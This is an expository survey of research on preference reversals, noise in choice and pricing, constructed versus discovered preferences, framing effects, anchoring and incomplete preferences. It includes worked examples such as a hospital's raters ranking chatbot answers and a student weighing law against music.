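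In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed a more specific process, in which people start from the prize and adjust down too little for the chance of losing. A simple version, in which each person has a habitual discount, doesn't fit Loomes and Pogrebna's data well. If it were right, people who priced long shots high would also tend to price safe bets high. But the rank correlation between people's prices for the long shot and the safe bet was only 0.28, compared with 0.92 for two different long shots.

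Scale compatibility implies that changing the units in which people value bets should change how they rank them. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested this with 151 people. One pair consisted of a safe bet, with a 94% chance of $4.75, and a long shot, with a 19% chance of $23.50. Both pay about $4.47 on average. Everyone chose between bets like these and then valued bets in one of two ways. In half the valuation tasks, people stated a money price. In the other half, they stated the chance of winning $24 that would be as good as the bet. Most choices favoured the safe bets, while average money prices were higher for the long shots. Valuations in probabilities favoured the safe bets, as the choices did, so the overall reversal disappeared.

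The same reversal happened with delayed payments. Another 152 people mostly preferred smaller, earlier payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days, to larger, later ones, such as $27 in 750 days. Yet they put a higher cash value on the later payments. They did not value the later payments more highly when they stated how long they would wait to receive $27.50 in place of each payment.

Scale compatibility can explain both results, but Shubatt and Yang have another explanation, in which people give no special weight to prizes or chances. People find two options hard to compare when each has a large advantage over the other. The 19% chance of $23.50 is hard to compare with cash because it offers a much bigger prize but will probably pay nothing. The 94% chance of $4.75 is easier to compare with cash because it is almost certain to pay.

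Shubatt and Yang suppose that people who are unsure of an option's value place it near the middle of the plausible range. The long shot could be worth anything from $0 to $23.50, so someone with no idea of its value would price it at $11.75. For the safe bet, the middle of the range is $2.38. Most people have some idea of what a bet is worth, so their prices fall between its value to them and the middle of the range. This raises the price of the long shot a lot and lowers the price of the safe bet a little.

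When people value each bet as a chance of winning $24, the long shot becomes easier to compare because it too offers a small chance of a similar prize. The safe bet is now harder to value, since it could be worth any chance up to 94%. The middle of that range is 47%, but a 19% chance of $24 would pay about as much on average, so erring toward the middle now raises the value people give the safe bet.

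People who valued the bets in money reported 56% more uncertainty about the long shots than about the safe bets, while those who valued them in probabilities reported 16% less. In the money group, preference reversals were about 16 percentage points more common among the more uncertain half, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

Loomes and Pogrebna's prices fit this account only in part. The middle of the safe bet's range was £6, so uncertainty should have pulled its price down from the £8.18 inferred from choices, but people priced it at £8.87. Something else seems to have pushed prices up, perhaps the extra weight on the prize that Tversky and colleagues proposed.

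### Choosing and matching

These explanations treat people's choices as the standard and look for errors in their prices, but choices can also depend on how preferences are elicited. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two programs for reducing road deaths. With program X, 500 people would die each year, and it would cost $55 million. With program Y, 570 would die, and it would cost $12 million. Asked to choose between them, 67% of people favoured program X.

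Other people did a matching task, in which they filled in one missing number out of the four to make the programs equally good. Suppose the cost of program X was missing and someone wrote $30 million. She would find the programs equally good if X cost $30 million, so at its actual cost of $55 million she should prefer Y. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X.

Choosing X means paying an extra $43 million to save 70 lives, or about $614,000 for each. People who match have to work out an exchange rate like this. People who choose can avoid it by picking the program that does better on the more important feature, which for most people is lives. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the prominence effect. Someone might reasonably think that the choices are distorted, because they take so little account of cost, or that the matching answers are, because few people think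 in exchange rates between lives and dollars.

### Can noise produce a reversal?

Choosing and pricing may also disagree when both methods are unbiased. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even if every person has stable preferences.

Suppose a gamble is worth exactly $10 to someone, and a researcher offers her $9 for it. She should refuse. But a random error shifts the gamble's apparent value each time she chooses, and a separate random error shifts it each time she states a price. Both errors are normally distributed and average zero. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is $4 for choices and $1 for prices, she will take the $9 in 40% of choices, but only 16% of her prices will be below $9. She looks more cautious when choosing, although neither method is biased. If the offer is $11, she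 looks less cautious when choosing, because she takes the money in only 60% of choices, while 84% of her prices are below $11.

When a person both chooses between two options and prices them, the noisier method gives answers closer to an even split. The two methods therefore give the same split only if their errors are alike or the person has no preference between the options. If preferences are stable and errors are symmetric, more than half of the answers under each method should still favour the option the person truly prefers.

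In a group, even that condition can fail. Suppose half the people truly prefer the safe bet and always choose it, but are so unsure of their prices that they price it higher only half the time. The other half truly prefer the long shot and always price it higher, but choose almost at random. The group will choose the safe bet 75% of the time and price it higher 25% of the time. This 50-percentage-point gap is the largest that symmetric errors and stable preferences can produce. If errors are also unrelated to people's preferences, and preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, both shares must again fall on the same side of one half.

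O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these conditions to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent projects by McGranaghan and colleagues. The safer option did better in choices than in prices in 72% of the first set and 80% of the second. The table shows the share of experiments in which they could statistically reject stable preferences.

| Assumptions | What stable preferences then require | Earlier experiments | Recent experiments |
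|---|---|---|---|
| Identical errors in both methods | Equal shares | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric errors unrelated to preferences, and symmetric preferences | Both shares on the same side of one half | 20% | 12% |
| Symmetric errors only | Shares no more than 50 points apart | 3% | 0% |

Under the assumptions in the second row, 80–90% of the experiments are compatible with stable preferences. The usual test, which checks whether the two shares are equal, is therefore of little use unless researchers have reason to think that choices and prices are equally noisy. The experiments still aren't good evidence for stable preferences, because a condition this loose will miss many real differences between methods.

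Symmetric errors alone could explain some of the classic results, but not all of them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's overall shares of 74% and 34% fall on opposite sides of one half, but they are only 40 points apart, which such errors could produce. The road-safety shares, 67% and 4%, are 63 points apart. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, people chose the safe bet 80% of the time, but only 14% of them had a higher median price for it, a gap of 66 points. Stable preferences combined with symmetric errors can't produce either of these larger gaps.

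Lopsided errors could explain why people choose one option but price the other higher, but only if they made a person's median answer when pricing differ from her median answer when choosing. Such a shift would ordinarily be called a bias. It might arise when people price a long shot, because the price they give has little room to fall below the bet's value and a lot of room to rise above it, as MacCrimmon and Smith pointed out in 1986.

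Noise can also make circular choices look systematic. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are indifferent between a safe bet and a long shot, and who value both at the same sure sum, but whose choices about the long shot vary more. When the experimenter offers a sum larger than that value, each person takes the long shot over the sum 27% of the time and the safe bet over the sum 7% of the time. In the circle that matches a standard reversal, a person takes the long shot over the sum (27%), the sum over the safe bet (93%), and the safe bet over the long shot (50%). The chance of all three is about 12.6%, compared with 2.6% for the opposite circle. The experimenter would see 12 or 13 circles in one direction and two or three in the other, though nobody's preferences are circular. Some of the 10% of reversals that Tversky and colleagues attributed to circular choices may therefore be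 noise.

Decision times also suggest that noise contributes to reversals. *Preference Reversals: Time and Again* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2016) found that people took longer over choices that led to a reversal than over other choices, which suggests that many of those choices were near-ties. Shubatt and Yang found that people were slower and less consistent when options were harder to compare. In a large set of choices between gambles, people changed their answer to a repeated question about 16% of the time for the easiest comparisons and nearly 30% for the hardest.

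But near-ties can't be the whole explanation. Of the 117 people who showed a standard reversal in Loomes and Pogrebna's study, 102 had chosen the safe bet all eight times. Noise probably accounts for some reversals, but a bias in pricing is needed to explain why so many are in the same direction.

### Linking each person's choices to her prices

Comparing two group-level shares discards information about which person gave which answers. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments, the same people made choices and stated values, so O'Donoghue and colleagues could link each person's choices to their stated values.

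One test looks at people whose stated value for a gamble was about the same as the amount on offer. If that amount is below the group's average value, a person who states a value that low has probably understated her true value, which is likely to be closer to the average. She should therefore choose the gamble more than half the time. But in 1,748 such cases, people chose the safer option 55% of the time. When the amount was above the average, they should have favoured the safer option, and they did, in 63% of 1,532 cases.

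O'Donoghue and colleagues then sorted the 424 experiments into 84 groupings. In each grouping, people valued the same gamble and chose between it and several different amounts. Assuming that preferences and errors are normally distributed, they estimated the average preference implied by the valuations and the average implied by the choices. The two averages differed significantly in 77% of the groupings by one statistical method and 82% by another. The same experiments had mostly passed the looser tests on group shares.

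Choices implied more caution than stated values in about half of the groupings and less in the rest, but the direction depended on the type of question. When people compared a sure sum with a gamble, their choices tended to be more cautious if the gamble had two possible outcomes, as in the classic studies, while their stated values tended to be more cautious if it had three. When people compared two gambles, neither method was consistently more cautious.

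This is a problem for the general claim that people are more cautious when they choose, but less of a problem for the original finding about safe bets and long shots. Only 14 of the 84 groupings compared a sure sum with a two-outcome gamble, and those agreed with the older results. But because the gaps run in different directions, a single bias, such as a general attraction to large prizes when naming prices, is less likely to explain all of them.

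The rejections also depend on assuming normal distributions. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that stated values in these data were not symmetric, since the median was $2.77 above the mean. A rejection might therefore reflect a wrong assumption about how errors or preferences are distributed, rather than a real difference between what people want when they choose and when they state a value.

### Which method should count?

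The evidence only partly supports economists who treat choices as the most reliable measure of preferences and blame any disagreement on the other method. If preferences are stable, O'Donoghue and colleagues' estimates imply that choices are much noisier than stated values, with an overall spread about twice as wide. Stated values may still be more biased, though, and they probably are for long shots priced in money, since changing the units removed the overall reversal without any change to the choices.

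Each method can also be consistent with itself while disagreeing with the other. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, people who gave one long shot a high price nearly always gave the other a high price as well. Loomes and Pogrebna also measured how much more each person valued the long shot than the safe bet, once from her prices and once from her choices. The two measures were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.005). A researcher who collected only prices would see consistent answers and no sign that people's choices disagreed with them.

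Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which method reveals true preferences. Agreement between choices and valuations in probabilities doesn't show that either method does, because both can share a bias. When a gap is too large or too regular for noise to explain, at least one method must be biasing the person's answers, or she must be forming a new preference for each question, as Slovic came to believe. The gap doesn't show which explanation is right, or that she lacks a ranking. In Shubatt and Yang's model, people have a complete and stable ranking but still choose one option and price the other higher.

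Governments face this problem when they value things such as clean air or safer roads by asking people what they would pay. If citizens price one project higher but would choose another, an agency that relies on prices may fund the project they would have turned down. Loomes and Pogrebna suggest that an agency that wants values to match choices could give each person a single choice, between the good and a randomly drawn sum of money, and estimate the value from thousands of such answers. Nobody has to name a price, but the method shows only what the group would choose, not whether any one person's answers are consistent.

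## Do people have settled preferences before they are asked?

People sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other. One of the two answers may show what a person really wants, or she may not have had a settled view until someone asked. Economists and psychologists have taken opposite positions on this, and they disagree about what should happen to these contradictions when people get practice, better information and a reason to be careful.

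### Discovered or constructed?

The economist Charles Plott defended settled preferences in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarizes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis" is that each person already has coherent preferences, but biases can keep her choices from reflecting them in an unfamiliar task. In Plott's view, her choices come to reflect those preferences once she has enough incentive and experience.

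In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. He quotes a joke that Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler told about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on preferences fits the third umpire best. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the researcher helps build a set of values instead of uncovering one.

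Contradictions can fade with practice under either Plott's or Slovic's view, so fading alone can't show which is right. If Plott is right, people should end up with the same answer however the researcher first asked, because they are discovering a preference they already had. If Slovic is right, people may become consistent by remembering an earlier answer and sticking to it, so their final answer could depend on how the researcher first asked.

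The same person can have existing preferences and also construct new ones while deciding. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to where they had started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon interprets this as people constructing preferences to serve the decision at hand, but they also seem to have had earlier preferences to return to.

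### Opinions that nobody holds

Some of the earliest evidence against settled preferences came from political surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that answers on several issues correlated so weakly over time that many people seemed to be answering at random. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion on those issues, and he called their answers non-attitudes.

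People may answer a survey question without having an opinion because they want to cooperate or don't want to look ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that answers given without an opinion, called non-attitudes, don't predict what people do and don't fit with their opinions on related subjects.

Unstable answers alone are weak evidence that people lack settled preferences. Suppose a yes-or-no question splits the public evenly, and the correlation between answers in two interviews is 0.3. That would happen if 30% of people had a firm opinion and the rest answered at random each time, or if everyone had a firm opinion but misreported it 23% of the time, perhaps because the question was vague. A third interview wouldn't help, since both cases would produce the same mix of answers. After ten interviews,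 about 30% of people would have given the same answer every time in the first case, compared with about 8% in the second. Few surveys ask anyone the same question ten times, so researchers usually rely on other signs, such as whether the answers predict behavior.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Non-attitudes are most likely when people don't know or care much about a subject. Framing effects, in which a change of wording changes the answer, occur even when people understand the question and think it matters.

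In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as lives lost.

| Wording | Sure program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: 28% |
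| Lives lost | 400 people will die: 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will: 78% |

The two sure programs are the same, and so are the two risky ones. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched between the sure and risky programs when the wording changed. Random error is a very unlikely explanation, because a gap of 50 percentage points is the largest that stable preferences and symmetric errors can produce.

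Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that the wording of a question sets that starting point. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and to accept it when they think about losses.

Pointing out the contradiction doesn't necessarily remove it. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky report that the effect persists even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People are typically puzzled when they see their conflicting answers. Even after rereading the problems, they want the sure program in one version and the risky program in the other, but they also want to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to a visual illusion rather than an arithmetic mistake, which people could simply correct.

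Other framing effects seem to have a solution that people accept. In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman described the example of a theatergoer who arrives to find she has lost either her ticket or the same amount in cash. Some people say they would not replace a lost ticket but would still buy one after losing the cash. When people answered the ticket question first, they often changed their minds after the cash question and decided to replace the ticket. When they answered the cash question first, they said they would buy a ticket in both cases. They seemed to think their answer about the cash was the better one.

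Kahneman said that people were "dumbfounded" when they saw their two answers to the disease problem, and that neither answer seemed to them more revealing of what they truly preferred. He concluded that "completeness fails". His observations were informal and he gave no counts, so they are only suggestive. Sugden doubts that people have steady views about which circumstances bring out their true preferences. But the contrast suggests a test in which a researcher shows people their contradictory answers and sees whether they withdraw one.

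### Letting people correct themselves

The idea that people would withdraw an inconsistent preference predates the evidence for it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that he had "corrected an error" by reversing one of his own preferences. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them. Sugden points out that they offered no evidence for this.

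*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested this in a three-stage experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

First, the participants decided which of six rules they wanted their choices to follow. One was transitivity. Another required someone who chose one gamble over a second to always make that choice. A third, dominance, required taking the gamble with the better chances of winning larger prizes. Participants saw the rules as diagrams in which colored circles stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, a participant could let the rule determine a relevant choice or make that choice herself. If a random draw picked that decision for payment, she received whatever the rule or her own choice gave her, so she had a reason to select only rules she agreed with.

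Next, the participants answered 33 questions about actual gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people in earlier studies often broke the rules on them.

Finally, whenever a participant's choices broke a rule she had selected, the screen showed her the rule beside those choices, with an explanation of the conflict. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave both unchanged.

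Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of each rule to check whether people would agree to any rule an experimenter showed them. Under reversed transitivity, for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants selected the sensible rules about 85% of the time and the reversed rules about 11% of the time.

Participants were no more likely to follow a rule if they had selected it as one they wanted to follow. They broke the rules they had selected 30% of the time and the others 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who selected transitivity, 43% broke it at least once. The table shows what participants did when they saw the conflicts between their choices and the rules they had selected.

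| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensible rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, participants changed their choices but were still inconsistent, or changed their choices and dropped the rule as well.

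When a participant changes a choice to follow a rule she endorsed, that is evidence that the choice was a mistake, because she is judging it by her own standard. She endorsed the rule before she knew that she would break it, and by the third stage she knows more than she did when she first chose. She could instead have decided that the rule was wrong. When participants resolved a conflict with a sensible rule by changing only their choices or only the rule, they changed their choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for reversed rules.

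But 36% is high for rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck designed to be unappealing. People who are shown a conflict seem to feel some pressure to remove it, and changing a choice about a small gamble is an easy way to do so. The pressure was more visible in a follow-up with 500 people online, which tested a single rule called independence. Under this rule, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third gamble. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with it, and changed them to fit its reverse in 31% of conflicts with the reverse. They dropped the rule in 24% of conflicts and its reverse in 22%. These revisions are therefore poor evidence that people regarded their original choices as mistakes.

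The online participants also took a test of reflective thinking. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. Some who revised their choices to fit the rule may have been deferring to it rather than seeing that they had made a mistake.

Conversely, some people may have left real mistakes uncorrected because they were tired. In the laboratory, participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise under a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version that charged participants $1 to choose for themselves instead of letting a rule choose, the share rose from 33% to 65%, and chance can't explain that increase.

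Other researchers have tried to change how much pressure people feel. In 1968 MacCrimmon talked participants through their violations in person, which probably put considerable pressure on them. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments on both sides, and few changed their minds. Two studies from 2019, one by Crosetto and Gaudeul and the other by Breig and Feldman, showed people their earlier decisions again and let them revise, without mentioning any principle. This removes most of the pressure but, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, makes it hard to tell whether the new answer is better than the old one. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball used an intermediate approach in a survey about retirement savings, explaining to people that their answers conflicted without naming the principle behind the conflict.

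Even when people revise their choices freely and thoughtfully, they may not be uncovering a ranking they already had. Suppose someone has chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A. Reversing any one of these choices makes her consistent, but each reversal gives a different ranking: ABC, BCA or CAB. If she had a ranking and slipped once, she should reverse the same choice whenever she faces this circle. If she had no ranking, she might reverse a different one next time. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had switched them all to what the rule would pick. This participant may have been using the rule to form a preference where they had no clear one before.

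So people's revisions are good evidence that they want to be consistent, and fairly good evidence that they would not defend many of their circular choices. They would be better evidence for Plott's position if researchers also showed that people make the same revisions on different occasions.

### Does experience remove the contradictions?

Plott expected people to discover their preferences largely through experience and incentives, and economists have tested this by giving people practice in experimental markets. The results for preference reversals were mixed. Slovic recounts that reversals survived in a 1986 experiment by Knez and Smith, who let participants trade bets with one another. They also survived in a 1985 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, who put inconsistent participants through a money pump. But Chu and Chu, in 1990, and Cox and Grether, in 1994, eliminated the reversals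 by combining repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Plott's hypothesis can explain why reversals disappear when inconsistency is penalized. But penalties give people a reason to make their prices match their choices, even if neither reflects what they want. The disappearance of a reversal shows that a person can learn to give consistent answers, but not whether they discovered an existing preference or constructed a new one.

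Other anomalies were harder to remove. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Sugden and several colleagues tested the discovered preference hypothesis by giving people repeated experience with real rewards, sometimes in markets. People often continued to violate expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. These results count against the claim that experience leads people to the preferences economists usually assume. They don't show that people had no consistent ranking, because someone can have one and still violate expected utility theory.

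Kahneman had a more general objection to Plott's approach, which explains consistent choices by a person's true preferences and uses psychology only to explain the exceptions. He compared this to a theory of vision that explains illusions but takes accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, and studying that error reveals something about how they judge distances in general. Similarly, the mental process that makes a person contradict herself in one setting may also produce her consistent answers in another.

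### Orderly prices from an arbitrary number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether people who start from different places end up with the same answer, because the two positions disagree on this prediction.

In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products. They first said whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random procedure decided whether they would actually buy a product, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The table shows the average of the most they would pay for four of the products.

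| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Highest fifth of students | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the other. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the prices were sensible relative to one another but an irrelevant number had set their general level.

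They explain it with a student whose digits are 25. She might have no exact value for either wine, only a rough range of $5 to $30 for the average bottle and $10 to $50 for the rare one. Since $25 falls within both ranges, her preferences don't determine whether she should buy at that price. She has to answer, though. If she says she would buy the average bottle, then to be consistent she has to say yes to the rare one too, and the prices she states later must both be above $25, with the rare wine higher. Her first arbitrary decision has set the level of her later answers. A person who remembers her earlier choices and wants her preferences to be transitive will never contradict herself, even if her first choice was arbitrary.

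People's unfamiliarity with the products might explain the result, so Ariely and colleagues also had people set a price for something they had just experienced. In one experiment, 132 people listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched noise. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would listen again if paid 10 cents, and others if paid 50 cents. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for listening to noises of different lengths. On average, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents and the 50-cent group for 60 cents.

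This experiment included a consistency check. After each price, the computer asked whether the person would accept 5 cents less and whether she would accept 5 cents more. If her answers didn't fit her price, it asked her to reconsider. People also asked for more money for longer noises, as they should: on average 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. But the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds, even though everyone heard the same noise.

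A market didn't close the gap between students given different starting figures either. In another experiment, groups of six to eight students bid against each other for the chance to be paid to listen to a noise. The three lowest bidders heard the noise and received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Students whose starting figure was 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents for each noise, while those whose starting figure was $1 earned 59 cents. In seven of the eight groups, the bids moved closer together over time, but toward a different arbitrary level in each group. Cox and Grether had also found that bidders adjusted their bids toward the market price, but bids can converge this way without leading people to a value they held beforehand.

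Later studies have found smaller effects than the early ones did, so it would be wrong to assume that an arbitrary number can usually triple the price people state. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of such effects on stated prices and found a moderate effect overall. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes a laboratory replication of the original experiments that found very weak effects for goods and none for gambles.

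The original results are also weaker evidence against settled preferences than they first appear. The students didn't know what a keyboard was worth in dollars, but nearly all of them knew that they valued it more than a trackball. In an experiment with longer noises, the starting number changed how much people wanted to be paid but had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream. People seem to have had a ranking of similar things but no firm sense of what each was worth in money. In three later studies, reported in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people could lack even a prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, despite having tried a sample of it.

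A combination of the two positions therefore fits the evidence better than either alone. People have many settled preferences, especially between similar things or when one option is clearly better, and they construct an answer when those preferences don't determine one. The share of answers they construct must depend on the question, so no experiment can give a single figure for all questions.

### When a method passes every check

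Coherent arbitrariness is a problem for anyone who judges an elicitation method by how consistent the answers are. If every student's digits had been 80, their prices would have looked like orderly valuations, and no check of one student's answers would have revealed the number's influence. The researchers could detect it only because students had different numbers.

A method can also give consistent answers because people are answering a different question from the one the researcher intended. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her answers would be stable and sincere but would measure informativeness instead of helpfulness.

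Suppose a hospital wants to know which of three chatbot answers best helps patients decide whether to have an operation. Answer A lists nine risks, B lists six and C lists three. The hospital asks a rater which answer is more helpful, and she always picks the one with more risks, because she thinks being helpful means giving more information.

She chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C, so her choices are transitive. She makes the same choices a month later, and again when the hospital reverses the order of the answers or writes "useful" instead of "helpful". When she scores each answer separately, she gives A 90 points, B 60 and C 30, so there is no preference reversal. If the hospital adds a tenth risk to A, she prefers the longer version. Other raters who understand "helpful" as she does agree with her every time.

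The hospital then gives each answer to a different group of patients and tests whether they understand their options. The long lists of risks confuse people. Only 40% of those who read A understand their options, compared with 60% for B and 80% for C. The raters' ranking is the reverse of the one the hospital wanted.

More repetition would not have exposed the problem, because each check compares the rater's answers only with other answers based on the same misreading. She has a real preference and reports it accurately, but it is about something other than what the hospital meant to ask. To discover this, the hospital has to ask her what she thinks "helpful" means or compare her ranking with something outside the questionnaire, as it did by testing the patients.

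## How can a missing preference be told from a tie or a mistake?

The rater who misread "helpful" had a ranking, though not the one the hospital wanted. Other people understand the question but have no ranking to give, because their preferences are incomplete. When they have to choose anyway, their answers may look like those of someone who is indifferent, or of someone who has a preference but makes mistakes.

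### Why leave two options unranked?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that a person can always either say which of two options she prefers or call them equally desirable. They conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can do neither. In 1962 Robert Aumann built a utility theory without the assumption. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) quotes him asking, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?"

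According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), the economist Amartya Sen called incompleteness in preferences "tentative" when it comes from missing information and "assertive" when it comes from conflicting values.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that many pairs of valuable things are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He thought that refusing to compare some goods is part of valuing them properly, so that someone willing to put a dollar value on a friendship has misunderstood friendship.

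Ruth Chang, another philosopher, agrees that "better", "worse" and "equally good" don't cover every case, but she thinks the options in the remaining cases can still be compared. In her example, Mozart was clearly a more creative artist than a very bad sculptor. If the sculptor improved in tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it would seem odd for one of those steps to make two comparable artists incomparable, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, she says they are "on a par". Her critics reply that arguments by tiny steps are unreliable, since the same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap. The dispute matters little for collecting preferences, because incommensurability and parity predict the same choices.

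### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use a test to show that such pairs are not ties. Raz's example was a choice between a legal career and a musical one. Suppose a student has an offer for each and prefers neither. The law firm then adds $1,000 to its salary. She prefers the new legal offer to the old one. If she had regarded the old offer and the musical career as tied, she should prefer the new offer to the musical career, because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. But she is as undecided as before, so she did not regard the two careers as tied.

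If she had to choose many times, her answers would depend on what was behind them.

| | Law or music? | Law with $1,000 more, or music? |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers law but sometimes makes a mistake | Mostly law | Mostly law |
| She is indifferent | Either | Law |
| She has no preference | Either | Either |

Random errors make the second row less clear-cut. An indifferent but careless student might still pick music now and then after the raise. But suppose she picks the better-paid of two otherwise identical legal jobs 99% of the time. If law and music were tied before the raise, the Bradley–Terry model implies that she should also pick the better-paid legal job over music 99% of the time. If she still picks music half the time, a tie with errors of that size can't explain her choices. A tie with much larger errors could, and errors may well be larger here because two careers are much harder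 to compare than two salaries.

The main objection to the test is that she has a ranking but is unsure of it. Perhaps music would suit her better by the equivalent of $20,000 a year. An extra $1,000 for law wouldn't change that or make her any surer. Similarly, one of two suitcases is probably heavier even if someone can't tell which, and adding a paperclip to one won't help them tell.

John Broome replies instead that "better" is vague. At a low enough legal salary, music is better for the student, and at a high enough one, law is. In between, Broome thinks, it is neither true nor false that law is better, just as it is neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. He argues that this vagueness rules out salaries at which each career is definitely not better than the other. If there were such salaries, the upper boundary of their range would surely be blurred. Just past it,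 music would definitely not be better, but it would be neither true nor false that law was. Broome holds, however, that if it is false that music is better and not false that law is, then law is better, so the boundary could not be blurred. His critics reject this principle.

The student isn't indifferent under either reply, because she doesn't judge the careers to be equal. But a better method of asking could help only if she has a hidden ranking, and the test alone can't show whether she does.

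### Several rankings at once

A single number for each option can't represent an unranked pair, but several numbers can. In a multi-utility representation, a person has a set of utility functions U instead of a single one, and Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, gives the rule that connects them to her preferences:

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

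A person prefers x to y if x scores at least as high as y on all the functions and higher on at least one. If x scores higher on some and y scores higher on others, the pair is unranked.

Suppose the student scores careers on pay, in tens of thousands of dollars, and on fulfilment, from 0 to 10. Her overall score for a career is w × pay + (1 − w) × fulfilment. She has no exact value for w, the weight on pay, but is sure it lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

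| Career | Pay | Fulfilment | Score if w = 0.3 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.20 | 6.00 |
| Law with $1,000 more | 8.1 | 4 | 5.23 | 6.05 |
| Music | 4 | 7 | 6.10 | 5.50 |

Music scores higher if w is 0.3 and law scores higher if w is 0.5, so she can't rank them. The raise adds a little to law's score at every weight, so she prefers the better-paid legal job to the other one, but music still scores higher than law at 0.3. Law would have to pay at least $110,000 for every weight to favour it, and $70,000 or less for every weight to favour music or produce a tie. Between those two salaries the careers are unranked. A tie is much rarer, because every weight has to give the two options the same score, which here happens only if they match on both pay and fulfilment.

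The functions in U can differ for other reasons. Nielsen and Rigotti describe a person who can't decide between two insurance policies. She may be unsure how much risk she is willing to bear, as in Aumann's theory. Or she may know that but be unsure how likely she is to fall ill. She then has one utility function and several sets of probabilities. The economist Truman Bewley developed the theory of this second case, in which she prefers one policy only if it is better under every set of probabilities she considers possible.

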